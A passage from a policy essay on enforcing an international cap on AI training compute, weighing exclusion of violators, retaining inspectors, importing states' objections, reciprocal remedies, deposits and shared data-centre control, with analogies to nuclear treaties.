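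Whether to include China therefore depends on which states are most likely to break the cap. Including it helps a great deal against a smaller country that imports chips. But with or without China, the coalition can't rely on exclusion alone if the likely violator is the United States or China itself.

### Keeping the inspectors

Chayes and Chayes warn that an excluded state may stop sharing information. This applies especially to powerful states, which are best able to withstand the consequences of expelling inspectors. North Korea left the IAEA three days after losing most of its technical aid. If China or the United States left an AI agreement in the same way, the other members could no longer see what was happening in its data centres, just when it had the most reason to speed up AI development.

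Members could respond by cutting benefits and leaving the monitoring in place. The draft by Scher and colleagues contains several measures that would survive a chip embargo. Its penalties include extra monitoring, and American and Chinese auditors would work inside high-risk organisations, though they would need the violator's permission. Satellites and whistleblowers could provide information without that permission. Members would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites or other remote surveillance, and would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. The United States and China would also run their own verification programmes and receive everything the treaty body learned.

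To keep inspectors in the violator's country, the other members would have to leave some of its benefits in place. In the earlier example, a member gains $10 billion a year from breaking the cap and loses $25 billion a year in benefits if the others exclude it. If they withdraw all $25 billion at once, the violator loses nothing more by expelling the inspectors. If they withdraw $15 billion and make the remaining $10 billion depend on continued inspections, the violator has a reason to let the inspectors stay.

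But this weakens the original threat. If 54 percent of breaches lead to exclusion, as before, a $15 billion penalty is an expected loss of only $8.1 billion, so the member would do better by breaking the cap. The penalty for a breach still has to exceed about $18.5 billion, which leaves at most $6.5 billion to deter a member from expelling inspectors. A government that valued secrecy more than that would still expel them.

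A state can also cut back monitoring without leaving a treaty, as Iran did with the NPT. In June 2022 the IAEA's Board criticised Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites, and Iran removed 27 of the agency's surveillance cameras. Satellites could still watch its buildings, but they could not replace the cameras inside. They would be an even worse substitute for monitoring AI, because a satellite can find a large data centre but can't tell whether its chips are training a model or answering customers' questions.

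### The objection from importing states

States that import chips could fairly object to a few exporters deciding who gets them. Under the November rule, for example, an Indonesian company may need a licence to receive the same chips that an American competitor in Indonesia can get by reporting every month (Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). When deciding whether to grant a licence, the US government also considers how closely the importing country coordinates with it on enforcement (Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*).

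One reply, which Belfield makes about China, is that universal conditions could be looser than today's national controls. The same applies to Malaysia or Indonesia, whose companies could meet a published test instead of applying for case-by-case licences, regardless of their government's relations with Washington. The AI Diffusion Rule gives some idea of how much looser a conditional system can be. A certified company in India or Poland could have installed more than six times the computing power otherwise allowed for its entire country (Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025)). However, the certificate would have come from the US Commerce Department, and an importing state would have more reason to trust one from a body on which it had a vote.

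The reply doesn't work for everyone. By Legal 500's count, roughly 150 countries are not on the US licensing list. Buyers there generally need no licence unless they have ties to a restricted country such as China, so compulsory inspections would add a burden. Importers in the listed countries would be better off only if exporters dropped their national controls once a buyer had passed inspection. If the United States kept its licences, Indonesian companies would have to satisfy both systems.

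Export quotas might be no fairer than current export practices. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes quotas that take account of safety, geopolitics and development. Exporters could cite development to reserve chips for poorer countries, but they could also cite geopolitics to defend almost any discrimination they practise now. Importers would have a stronger guarantee of fair treatment if the same inspections applied to data centres in the United States and China.

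### What could supplement exclusion?

When members depend too much on a violator to exclude it, they may be able to suspend a matching obligation of their own, which is called a reciprocal remedy. After Russia suspended its participation in New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, in February 2023, the United States stopped sending it data about American missiles and bombers. Both governments said they would continue to respect the treaty's main limits. The American response was proportionate and placed little burden on the United States, but it didn't bring Russian inspections back, and each side ended up knowing less about the other. In an AI agreement, barring a state's inspectors from one's data centres because it had closed its own would have the same drawback, and exceeding the training cap because the other state had done so would be worse.

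A deposit would avoid the problem of members being unwilling to act. Each member would place money with a neutral institution and lose it after a confirmed breach. The institution would only have to keep the money, so no member would have to give up trade. If a breach is worth $10 billion a year and inspectors have a 60 percent chance of detecting it, the deposit must exceed $16.7 billion for every year the member expects to benefit, or $50 billion for three years. Poorer states couldn't afford this, but the other members could instead withhold part of the computing power promised to them. The sum might be too small to deter the United States or China, because a government that expected a military advantage from an AI model could accept losing the deposit. The money would also have to be held where the depositor couldn't seize it.

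Shared control aims to prevent the breach itself. The largest clusters could sit in buildings staffed by several countries, and a big training run could require approval from more than one of them. Belfield lists this kind of multiparty control as a feature that chips might have. Chatham House argues that an AI system is harder to circumvent or corrupt when no single actor controls every layer.

But partners in a shared data centre have to trust the country that hosts it. In the 1970s Iran bought a stake in Eurodif, a uranium enrichment plant in France, and after its 1979 revolution it never received enriched uranium from the plant. Iranian officials have since cited this as a reason to enrich uranium at home. A host could likewise take over a shared data centre and run the chips alone, if it could get past any locks built into them. Placing American and Chinese clusters in third countries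 would make such a takeover harder, but a government that expected AI to decide its next war would be reluctant to send its best chips abroad.
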